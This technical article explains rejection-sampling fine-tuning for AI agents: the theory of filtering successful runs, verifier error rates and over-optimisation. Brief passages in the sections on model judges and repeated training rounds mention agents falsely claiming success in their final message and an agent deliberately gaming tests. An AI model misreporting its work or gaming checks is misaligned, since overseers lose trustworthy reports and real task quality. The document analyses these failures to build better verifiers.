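$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, u(\tau), \qquad u(\tau) = \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}$$

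The ratio u is above 1 for runs that have become more likely and below 1 for runs that have become less likely. For every positive number u, $u \ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting the right-hand side for u gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; p + p\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P_\theta(\tau) - \log P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big]$$

Only $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ depends on the new parameters, and its average over accepted runs is the negative of the RFT loss, plus a constant. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate.

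At the old policy, u is 1 for every run, so the average in the formula is zero and the floor equals the true success rate, p. As the policy changes, each successful run contributes a gap of u − 1 − log u, which is 0.005 at u = 1.1 but 1.61 at u = 4. Suppose p is one quarter, the environment is fully predictable, and the new policy matches q perfectly. Each successful run is then four times as likely as before. The true success rate is 100%, but the floor guarantees only 0.25 × (1 + 1.39), or 60%.

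*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound without the constants, as $J(\theta) \ge p\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log P_\theta(\tau)]$. That inequality is true but almost uninformative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and a success rate is never negative. With the constants included, the lower bound equals the success rate at the old policy.

### Sampling and fitting as expectation-maximisation

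In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues interpret the same procedure as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model. Here we know that the agent solved the task, and the hidden part is the run that solved it.

In the expectation step, the developers find out which runs are likely given success under the current policy. The answer is q, and sampling runs and discarding the failures draws from it. In the maximisation step, they adjust the parameters to make those runs more probable, which is supervised fine-tuning. For a single task, the supporting inequality is

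$$\log J(\theta) \;\ge\; \log p + \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P_\theta(\tau) - \log P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big]$$

Both sides of the bound equal log p at the old policy. The maximisation step can't lower the right side, because it can always leave the parameters unchanged, so the success rate can't fall. This bound contains the same average as the previous one, so it leads to identical training, but it is tighter. In the example with p = 1/4, the lower bound on the success rate is 100% instead of 60%. Some of the previous bound's looseness therefore comes from the inequality Qin and Springenberg use, not from the training.

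With several tasks, the guarantee applies to the sum of log p over the tasks, if each task has equal weight. The model can still get worse at one task if it improves more on others.

This reading also explains why ReST-EM can restart each round from the original model. The accepted runs define the target of the maximisation step, so in theory the starting parameters do not affect the result. In practice they do, because training stops before it reaches the optimum.

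### What filtering does at each step

A successful run may contain forty actions, and the loss treats them all alike. Yet filtering changes some actions' probabilities much more than others. For a history h and an action a, let Q(h, a) be the chance of eventual success if the agent takes a and then continues with the old policy. Let V(h) be the chance of success from h before it chooses. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted runs through h that took action a is

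$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

Filtering multiplies each action's probability by its chance of leading to success, Q(h, a), and divides by V(h) so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely. A directory listing that has no effect on the outcome has Q(h, a) = V(h), so it appears equally often in accepted runs and in all runs. Its probability stays the same on average, although it can rise or fall by chance in a small dataset. Given enough runs, a single pass-or-fail result per run can therefore teach an agent about each of forty steps.

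The formula also limits how quickly a rare action can become common. Since Q(h, a) can't exceed 1, one round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V(h). If the agent succeeds 25% of the time from some point, even an excellent action that it takes there 1% of the time can reach at most 4% after one round.

Suppose an agent has to download a file from one of two unreliable servers. Server A works 90% of the time and server B 60%, and the agent picks each half the time. Out of 100 runs, 45 succeed with A and 30 with B, for a success rate of 75%. Of the 75 accepted runs, 60% use A. A policy that imitates these runs succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Each round of filtering and imitation multiplies the odds of choosing A by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

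| Rounds of RFT | Chance of choosing A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 83.1% |
| 9 | 97% | 89.2% |

The best policy always picks server A and succeeds 90% of the time. One round of RFT closes only a fifth of the gap to that policy. Training longer on the first batch doesn't help, because 40% of the accepted runs use server B. A policy that never chose B would assign those runs zero probability, making its loss infinite.

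### Why luck slows the improvement

The 30 accepted runs with server B were lucky. The filter checks only whether a run succeeded, and the new policy can copy the choice of server but not the luck. Russo distinguishes between good actions and favourable responses from the environment. Both contribute to the accepted runs, but a policy trained on those runs reproduces only the actions.

Most of the change that filtering makes in this example is due to luck, as measured by KL divergence. The filtered distribution over whole runs, including whether the download worked, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.75) = 0.29 from the old one. The change in the choice of server accounts for only 0.02 of that. The remaining 0.27 comes from keeping only runs in which the chosen server happened to work.

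The result would be different if the failures with B came from the agent's own later mistakes, such as typing the wrong command after the download. The filter would also reject runs with those mistakes, so a policy that imitated the accepted runs perfectly would succeed every time. This is possible in principle when the environment is fully predictable, as it nearly is for a maths problem with a fixed answer. Luck has more effect on agents that use live websites or run tests with random results.

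Russo gives an exact formula for the relative improvement at a single decision: the standard deviation of the actions' success chances, divided by their mean, then squared. Russo calls this quantity action-influence. For the two servers it is (0.15/0.75)², or 4%, which matches the rise from 0.75 to 0.78. The improvement is much smaller when two equally likely actions have success chances of 0.495 and 0.505. One round then raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

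The same quantity equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, another measure of how much the policy changes. Exact filtering therefore never changes the policy more than it improves it, in relative terms, and it can't lower the success rate. When it fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. Developers can check for this failure without new rollouts by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assign along the accepted runs.

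Exact filtering assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Russo also bounds the harm from an imperfect fit. If the extra loss summed over a whole run is Δ, then in a predictable environment the trained model's success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the exactly filtered policy's. An extra loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Over 40 steps, that loss averages 0.0005 per step, so small errors in a long run can cancel the guaranteed improvement.

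With graded rewards, luck can cause another problem because developers choose the cut-off. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions. One reliably scored about 0.9, and the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often scored near 0 or 1. A moderately high cut-off favoured the reliable action and improved the policy much more than a filter that followed the average score. A cut-off that was too high favoured the other actions, because they sometimes scored nearly 1, and made the policy worse than before.

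### What the theory leaves open

A task the agent never solves, like task D in the four-task example, provides no training signal under any weighting. Davis and Recht point out that policy-gradient methods with 0/1 rewards share this limit, and that none of these algorithms can make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer. An unsolved task can become solvable if training on other tasks teaches the agent a skill the task requires, but the algebra does not guarantee this.

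RFT also doesn't push the policy away from failures. Failed runs lose probability only because successful ones gain it. The discarded runs in the server example contain useful evidence. A failed in 5 of 50 runs and B in 20 of 50, so anyone who saw all 100 runs would switch to A at once.

Adding the failures back with a reward of −1 is risky if the policy trains for long on old runs. Le Roux and colleagues show that the loss then splits, apart from a constant, into a pull and a push:

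$$p\;\mathrm{KL}(q_{+}\,\|\,P_\theta)\;-\;(1-p)\;\mathrm{KL}(q_{-}\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

Here $q_+$ is the distribution of the old policy's successful runs and $q_-$ that of its failed runs. The pull toward $q_+$ ends when the policy matches it, but the push away from $q_-$ never ends, because the second divergence can grow without limit as the failed runs' probabilities approach zero. In the team's experiments, the model's output eventually degenerated. The lower bound also fails here, because multiplying the inequality behind it by a negative reward turns it into an upper bound, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds will increase.

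RFT avoids this danger by discarding failed runs, so training never pushes their probability down, but the policy then stays closer to its data and needs fresh runs sooner. Le Roux's team proposes TOPR, an algorithm that keeps the failures but multiplies the downward push on each one by $P_\theta(\tau)/P_{\text{old}}(\tau)$, capped at 1, so the push fades as the failed run becomes unlikely.

RFT has no drift penalty, so a model that memorises individual runs can move further from the old policy than the target distance, log(1/p). For example, if the old policy gives a 10,000-token run an average probability of 0.9 per token (a geometric mean), a policy that always reproduced that run would have a KL divergence of about 1,054 from the old one, compared with 1.39 for the filtered distribution at p = 1/4. Developers can prevent this with more varied data or fewer training passes.

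These results concern success on the tasks that supplied the runs. Whether the agent also improves on new tasks depends on how the model generalises, which only experiments can show. Apart from the bound on imperfect fit, Russo doesn't analyse the effects of finite data and large-scale training, and warns that repeated rounds could stall. Filtering doesn't make the agent explore, so a policy that repeatedly chooses a poor action may never produce the run that would correct it.

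### Reweighting the accepted runs

Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) to stop the floor from falling behind. It multiplies each accepted run's loss by a weight,

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{recent}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}$$

where $P_{\text{recent}}$ comes from a slightly older copy of the model in training. If the copy is close to the current policy, the floor is close to the true success rate, and every step, not only the first, approximately follows the policy gradient. In the server example, once the policy chooses A 60% of the time, a run with A has a weight of 1.2 and a run with B a weight of 0.8. The accepted set now favours A more strongly, and the policy keeps moving until it always picks A. Qin and Springenberg found this in a simulation with success chances of 1 and 0.5. Ordinary SFT chose the better action two-thirds of the time, and iw-SFT learned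 to choose it always.

Long runs make these weights unstable. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability it had before, the weight is about 21,000, and one run can dominate the training. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip the weights, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

Most of the evidence comes from single-answer reasoning, not from agents. Qin and Springenberg trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated solutions to hard problems. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three answers. For the first AIME paper of 2025, which has 15 questions, their model card reports 53.3% for iw-SFT and 60.0% for ordinary SFT, a difference of one answer in favor of ordinary SFT. The solutions came from another model whose probabilities the researchers couldn't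 compute. They used the starting model's probabilities instead, so the weights weren't quite those in the theory.

They also tested multi-step control of simulated robots, using a version that gives more weight to higher-scoring runs. The weighting raised the score from 66.2 to 75.8 on mixed-quality data for a walking robot, but made no difference on data from an expert controller.

The loss does nothing to prevent drift, so training can improve one skill while weakening another. In another team's tests, reported in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), iw-SFT raised the AIME 2024 score from 11.25 to 17.64 but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.94 to 43.92.

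*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced a related method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each token by the model's current probability for it. In the first section's example, an accepted action with a probability of 0.01 contributed 4.61 to the loss. Under DFT, it would contribute only 0.05 if it were a single token. The model thus learns mostly from actions that were already fairly likely under the model. Zhu and colleagues added a KL penalty to DFT to keep the model near its starting point, and called the result anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). They compared the methods on fixed sets of worked answers, with 10,000 medical examples for one model and 100,000 maths examples for another.

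| Method | Average medical score | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 |

DFT helped in maths, where the starting model already had relevant skills, and hurt in medicine, where the model needed new facts. The KL penalty removed the harm but raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes in the medical experiment, because the training software must hold a second copy of the model. The same paper gives iw-SFT a medical average of 33.0 in one table and 36.3 in another, so its rank relative to ordinary SFT is unclear.

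The theoretical case for DFT is weaker than these results. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than ordinary SFT's, but they compare the two after dropping constants that differ between the methods. With the constants restored, the ordinary bound is exact at the old policy, so no other bound can be tighter there.

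## What can the filter check, and how often is it wrong?

In the algebra so far, we counted a run as successful if the filter accepted it. Real filters accept some bad runs and reject some good ones, and the training algorithm can't distinguish these mistakes from correct decisions. How much they harm training depends on the kind of check and how hard the tasks are.

Agent projects use five main kinds of check:

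| Check | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | How the finished program or machine behaves | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Reference answer | The final answer | Lucky guesses, and right answers in unexpected wording |
| Language model as judge | The record of the run, including screenshots | Small failures in a long record, and false claims of success |
| Trained reward model | The record of the run, which it turns into a score | Errors in kinds of run it hasn't seen |
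| Tool-using verifier | Whatever it can compute or look up | Errors it doesn't think to test for |

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) sort verifiers for coding agents by two other features: whether they judge only the result or also the steps, and whether their developers trained them for the job.

### From error rates to bad data

Let t be the share of good runs that a verifier accepts, and f the share of bad runs that it accepts. If the agent makes N runs with success rate p, then pN runs are good and tpN of them pass. The other (1 − p)N are bad, and f(1 − p)N of those pass. The share of kept runs that are good, called the precision, is

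$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of good runs (t = 0.95) and 5% of bad runs (f = 0.05). Its precision, the share of accepted runs that are good, is 95% on a task with a success rate of 0.5, 68% at 0.1 and 28% at 0.02. Precision falls on harder tasks because they produce many more bad runs for each good one.

The filter multiplies the odds that a run is good by t/f, where t is the share of good runs it accepts and f is the share of bad runs it accepts. With t at 0.95 and f at 0.05, the ratio is 19. At a success rate of 0.02, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the ratio would have to be 441 for 90% of the kept runs to be good. If t stayed at 0.95, the filter could accept only about one in 460 bad runs.

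The four-task example looks different with this imperfect verifier. Each task again gets eight tries.

| Task | Success rate | Expected runs kept | Good share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6.9 | 99% |
| B | 0.5 | 4.0 | 95% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.1 | 68% |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

The training set now includes runs from task D, all of them bad because the agent can't solve it. About 8% of the set is bad if the developers keep every accepted run, and about 20% if they keep only one per task, because the cap shifts the data towards hard tasks, where accepted runs are more likely to be bad. Extra rollouts on hard tasks also give bad runs more chances to pass. After 64 tries at task D, the chance that at least one has passed is 96%.

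These figures assume f is the same on every task. It could be lower on hard tasks if failures there are more obvious, or higher if they are subtler.

### Executed tests

Besides running a patched program, tests can check the final state of a machine, such as whether a certain file has the right contents, regardless of which commands the agent used. An agent that claims success without doing the work will usually fail these tests.

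Tests can't catch errors in behavior they don't exercise. SWE-bench takes its tests from the code change that fixed the original issue, and the developers wrote them to confirm that fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. A correct patch has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The only test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

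Yu's team used a language model to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for code near each fix that the original tests didn't reach. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and further tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had written 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8%. In a manual check, the team found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the reference fix, and corrected those tests. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041.

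The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. We can use the same figures to estimate f, the share of bad attempts that pass. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. If the strengthened tests are right and all 3,959 were bad, then 2,184 of the 6,143 bad attempts passed. That puts f at about 36%, or 30% on the stricter count, far above the 5% in the example. Precision was still 80% because these agents solve most of the tasks. A weaker agent with the same f and a success rate of 0.1 would produce a training set in which three-quarters of the runs were bad.

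In a sample of 100 newly rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Training an agent on these incomplete fixes gives it examples of stopping once the main case works.

Other measurements are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual review of 251 patches from an early agent in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution and found that four (1.85%) were wrong. Its tasks are small programs that are already nearly correct, so there are fewer ways for a patch to be wrong and still pass. SWE-bench patches change large projects, which are the source of most agent training data for software, so the higher figures are the better guide to how often a filter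 accepts wrong patches.

Tests also reject good runs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions. Others have tests so weak that incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found weak tests in 4.1% of tasks, and its human reviewers found them in 9.4%.

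Datacurve, which promotes a rival benchmark, measured both errors on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company had a language model judge runs by 10 model configurations on 30 tasks. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If those figures correspond to f and 1 − t, and the success rate is 0.1, about half of the kept runs would be good.

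If a filter rejects good runs systematically rather than at random, it changes what the agent learns as well as reducing the training data. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a version of the desktop benchmark. Every run that passed was good, but one annotator found 37 good runs that the scripts had rejected, and another found 35. In one of these runs, the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, it had put a new spreadsheet column in position D, but the script checked only column C. Training on runs filtered by the script that rejected the shell commands would teach the agent to avoid the shell, even where it works well.

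A patch that passes correct tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would decline to merge about half of the patches that pass, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches. Maintainers consider more than correctness, and a filter that uses only tests doesn't select for the other qualities they want.

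### Matching a reference answer

For search and question-answering agents, the filter can often compare the final answer with a known correct one. This takes little compute, but it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer. An agent that guesses on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, so the ratio t/f can't exceed 5 for runs that end in a guess. Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but their answers are also harder to match because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1,000 km" and "a thousand kilometres". Developers often use a language model to compare the agent's answer with the correct one, which introduces some of the errors of a model judge.

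A lucky guess is a false positive if the developers want to teach sound research habits, and they then need another check to catch it. Some coding projects use a looser match. SERA, for example, compares the lines of a patch with those of a reference patch.

### A language model as judge

A judge can assess tasks that have neither tests nor a known answer, such as finding a product on a live website and putting it in a basket. Long runs are hard to judge because the decisive evidence may be in one screenshot out of a hundred, and because the agent may claim in its final message that something happened when it didn't.

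Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared three judges with human labels. The WebVoyager judge gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and also uses the list of actions. Their own Universal Verifier writes success criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and prioritizes this visual evidence over the agent's claims. It also checks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket.

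All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The table also shows the precision these error rates would give on tasks with a success rate of 0.1.

| Judge | t and f, 140 runs | Precision at p = 0.1 | t and f, 106 runs | Precision at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 76%, 45% | 16% | 88%, 60% | 14% |
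| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56%, 10% | 38% | 82%, 28% | 25% |
| WebJudge, original model | 67%, 22% | 25% | 88%, 40% | 20% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43%, 7% | 41% | 71%, 26% | 23% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68%, 1% | 88% | 69%, 8% | 49% |

The original WebVoyager judge would do barely better than keeping every run, which gives 10%. Both older judges became stricter with a stronger model, but they also rejected more good runs. The Universal Verifier was better at telling good runs from bad, though it rejected about 31% of the good ones. That is usually acceptable for RFT because developers can sample more runs to replace those they lose.

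Its false-positive rate on the second set was 8%, but the reported accuracy and error rates imply that more than a third of the runs it accepted were bad, because only about 17% of the 106 runs were good. The samples are also small, and the 1% figure is based on about 60 failed runs.

Human labels are uncertain too. Annotators on the second set agreed with one another only moderately. When they saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed real errors the first time or deferred to a confident explanation.

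A judge can do much better than this. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses one to filter training runs for agents that combine a graphical interface with a command line, keeping runs that score at least 0.75. Three annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores checked 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs across 16 applications. Of the accepted runs, 475 (99%) were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. This audit measures the precision of the kept data directly, so it needs no assumption about p, but the 99% applies only to that mix of agents and tasks.

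### Code checks against a judge

One experiment compares executed checks with a judge by training agents on the runs each accepts. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write about a million terminal tasks, each with its own test code. Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted them, and 50,733 runs passed the tests and the later clean-up, or about five per 100 tasks.

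The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on sets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 runs, using either runs that had passed the test code or runs that GPT-5.1 had judged successful without executing anything. They tested the resulting agents on Terminal-Bench 1.0. Test-checked runs produced better agents at all four sizes, with the clearest advantage between 1,000 and 4,000 runs. Agents trained on test-checked runs scored 25%, 26%, 28% and 28% at the four sizes, and 35% with the full set. The model scored 5% before this training.

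The judge may have done worse because so few runs succeeded. By the precision formula, at that success rate even a judge that accepted 90% of good runs and only 10% of bad ones would keep about two bad runs for every good one. This explanation is a guess, because Wu's team didn't report the judge's actual error rates. The benchmark is also small, with a margin of error of about six points on a single score, but the judge did worse at all four sizes, which is some evidence that the difference is real. The comparison also held the number of runs fixed, whereas in practice a judge could supply more runs from a wider range of tasks because it needs no test code.

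### Trained models that only read the run

Developers usually train a reward model for agents on runs labelled by tests, then use it where no tests exist. Dockerless is one example for coding agents. The model can also rank two runs that both pass, which a test suite can't do.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained one on about 100,000 coding runs. It reads the whole run and the final patch, then answers yes or no to whether the agent solved the issue. The score comes from the log-probabilities of the two answers:

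$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

Shum's team evaluates the scores in three ways. The first is the success rate when the model picks the best of 32 runs per task. The second is AUC, the chance that a random good run scores higher than a random bad one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The third is calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the runs it scores near 0.9 succeed.

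On SWE-bench Verified runs from the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.051. Picking the run it scored highest out of 32 raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. An older verifier from the SWE-Gym project had nearly the same AUC, 0.776, but a calibration error of 0.223. Picking with it gave a success rate of 51.2%, slightly worse than a single attempt. A verifier that ranks runs well on average can therefore still give its highest score to a failed run.

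Two early models from Shum's team improved best-of-k selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but only the first worked for reinforcement learning. It had an AUC of 0.764 and a calibration error of 0.077. The second had an AUC of 0.669 and a calibration error of 0.210, and reinforcement learning with its scores collapsed. The team didn't use the scores to filter data for supervised training, but poor calibration would probably also harm a filter with a fixed cut-off, because it compares scores across tasks.

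The model also has to be able to read the whole run. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the runs, compared with 99.5% at 128,000. The runs that don't fit are often solutions to hard tasks.

Hu and Chong trained a verifier that writes an explanation before its verdict. They started with a public pool of 258,000 coding runs, 155,000 of which had passed their tests, and removed runs that were too long or lacked a patch. GPT-5.5 compared pairs of runs on the same issue, one passed and one failed, and explained why the results differed. A 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,390 of these explanations, then trained further by reinforcement learning on about 109,000 more runs, where it received a reward for each verdict that matched the test results. The test set contains 43,445 runs on other issues.

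| Verifier | Accuracy | Good runs accepted (t) | Bad runs accepted (f) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every run | 66% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Untrained model | 57% | 85% | 85% | 1.0 |
| After supervised training | 66% | 67% | 38% | 1.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 36% | 2.4 |

The untrained model accepted good and bad runs equally often, so it was useless as a filter. Supervised training made its verdicts informative, but they were only as accurate as accepting every run. The final model's precision on the test set is 82%, mostly because two-thirds of those runs were good. If only 10% of the runs were good, its precision would be about 21%. Performance also varied by data source. On runs from the R2E-Gym collection, the final model was 62% accurate, while accepting every run would have been 68% accurate.

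Both projects treat test results as correct, so their models also learn from the tests' mistakes. Shum's team removed tasks that no run had passed, since the tests for those tasks might be unfair. This helps with tests that are too strict but not with tests that are too weak.

### Verifiers that use tools

A verifier that can run code can check calculations directly instead of relying on its own arithmetic or the agent's account. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for maths problems. A forward check tests whether each step, from the given facts to the answer, follows from the one before. A backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem. In each check, the verifier makes a plan, carries it out using Python where useful, and outputs true or false.

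The team trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to do both, and the first stage was itself RFT. A language model generated checking runs, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the known truth, then moved on to reinforcement learning. The finished verifier was tested on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it picked the best of 128 solutions to each problem and was right 79.0% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter reward model without tools reached 55.4%. Qwen3-4B-Think, a model of the same size as the verifier that checks by reasoning in text alone, reached 72.4%, so tools and training together probably added closer to seven points than to 24.

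Those results are for written solutions, and the paper gives no false-positive rates. For agents, *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes a verifier that operates the desktop itself to inspect an agent's work. An audit found that the benchmark's scripts had wrongly rejected runs the verifier accepted, which had made the verifier seem imprecise. A verifier like this needs a copy of the environment in its final state, so each check takes more resources than reading a record of the run.

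### Turning a score into a filter

Developers can filter runs by score in three ways, one of which is to keep every run that scores above a cut-off. The number of runs kept then varies by task, and an unsolved task can rightly contribute none. A cut-off works well only if a given score, such as 0.9, means the same thing on every task.

Developers can also keep a top fraction of all runs, such as the best 10%. This fixes the size of the training set regardless of how many runs are good. If only 5% of the runs are good, at least half of the kept runs will be bad, even with a perfect ranking.

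The third rule, best of n, samples n runs per task and keeps the one with the highest score. It compares runs only within a task, so a model that scores every run on some task too high does no harm. But it keeps a run even if all n failed.

Best of n has a known divergence from the original policy. Rank all the runs the policy could produce on a task from worst to best, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a run's position. A random run is equally likely to be anywhere, while the best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

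$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of about 1.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at n = 8 and 3.2 at n = 64. It is exact if no two runs tie. With ties it is only an upper bound, because choosing randomly among tied runs doesn't change their relative probabilities. For example, if the score is 0 or 1 and a fraction p = 1/4 of the runs succeeds, the true divergence is 0.95 at n = 8 and never exceeds log(1/p), or 1.39, however large n becomes.

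### Over-optimisation

The run that a reward model scores highest may be good, or it may be a bad run that the model scores too highly. Sampling more runs makes both kinds more likely to appear. Beyond some point, selecting more strictly by score can keep raising the scores of the chosen runs while their real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they selected single answers by a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best of n, it followed the curve

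$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

The same thing happens with coding agents. When Shum and colleagues trained reward models on fewer than 5,000 runs, the success rate of the selected runs could fall as the number of candidates grew towards 32. With more than 20,000 training runs, the success rate generally kept rising. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar kind of run, and one bad run with an inflated score is enough to make the selection wrong.

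Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model called EurusPRM-Stage2 became less accurate on the maths word problems of GSM8K as it was given more candidate answers to choose from. Its picks were right 66.0% of the time with 32 candidates, 62.1% with 64 and 57.5% with 128. A tool-using verifier stayed near 93% throughout.

Repeated rounds of RFT increase the selection pressure, and the result depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose t = 0.95, f = 0.05, the initial success rate is 0.1, and the policy imitates its kept runs perfectly. After one round, 68% of its runs are good. If the mistakes are random, a second round again multiplies the odds of a good run by t/f = 19, which raises the share to 98%. If they are systematic, every kind of bad run that passed once will pass again, so the share stays at 68% even though the verifier passes every run.

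A fixed test suite makes systematic mistakes because the same wrong patch passes every time. An agent that deliberately games the tests is the extreme case. A second check of a different kind helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's. Passing two fully independent checks with these rates would multiply the odds that a run is good by 361. At a success rate of 0.02, adding the second check would raise precision from 28% to 88%, but the two checks together would reject about one good run in ten.

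## Does discarding failed runs produce a better agent?

In theory, imitating successful runs makes an agent more likely to succeed, but developers can't tell from theory how much performance they would lose by keeping the failed runs. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning the same model twice, once on all the runs and once on only those that passed the filter, and comparing the two agents on a benchmark. Several projects made this comparison in 2026, with conflicting results. Training on unfiltered runs halved the model's average score in one project, while the strictness of the filter made no clear difference in another.

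Researchers can compare agents trained on filtered and unfiltered runs in two ways. If both training sets come from the same pool of runs, the filtered set is smaller, and the result shows whether filtering helps despite the loss of data. If both sets contain the same number of runs, the result shows whether a failed run is less useful for training than a successful one. Even if filtering produces a better agent when the sets are the same size, it can produce a worse one when it shrinks the training set.

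### Similar scores at every cut-off

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained coding agents on data that they never checked with tests. Their teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, works on each task twice. In the first rollout, it gets a randomly chosen function from a code project and a vague prompt naming one of 51 types of problem, and it makes a change that seems to fit. It then writes a description of the change, like one a developer might submit. In the second rollout, it sees only this description and tries to reproduce the change. The filter measures how much of the first patch, $P_1$, reappears in the second, $P_2$:

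$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

The bars denote the number of changed lines, so r is 1 if the second patch contains every changed line of the first and 0 if it contains none.

The team fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B on second-rollout runs with cut-offs of 0 (no verification), 0.25, 0.75 and 1. They used only runs that fit within 32,768 tokens, in sets of up to 7,400. The resulting agents scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified at every cut-off, differing by at most 2.9 percentage points. Training on runs from the first rollout, which have no earlier patch to match, worked about as well.

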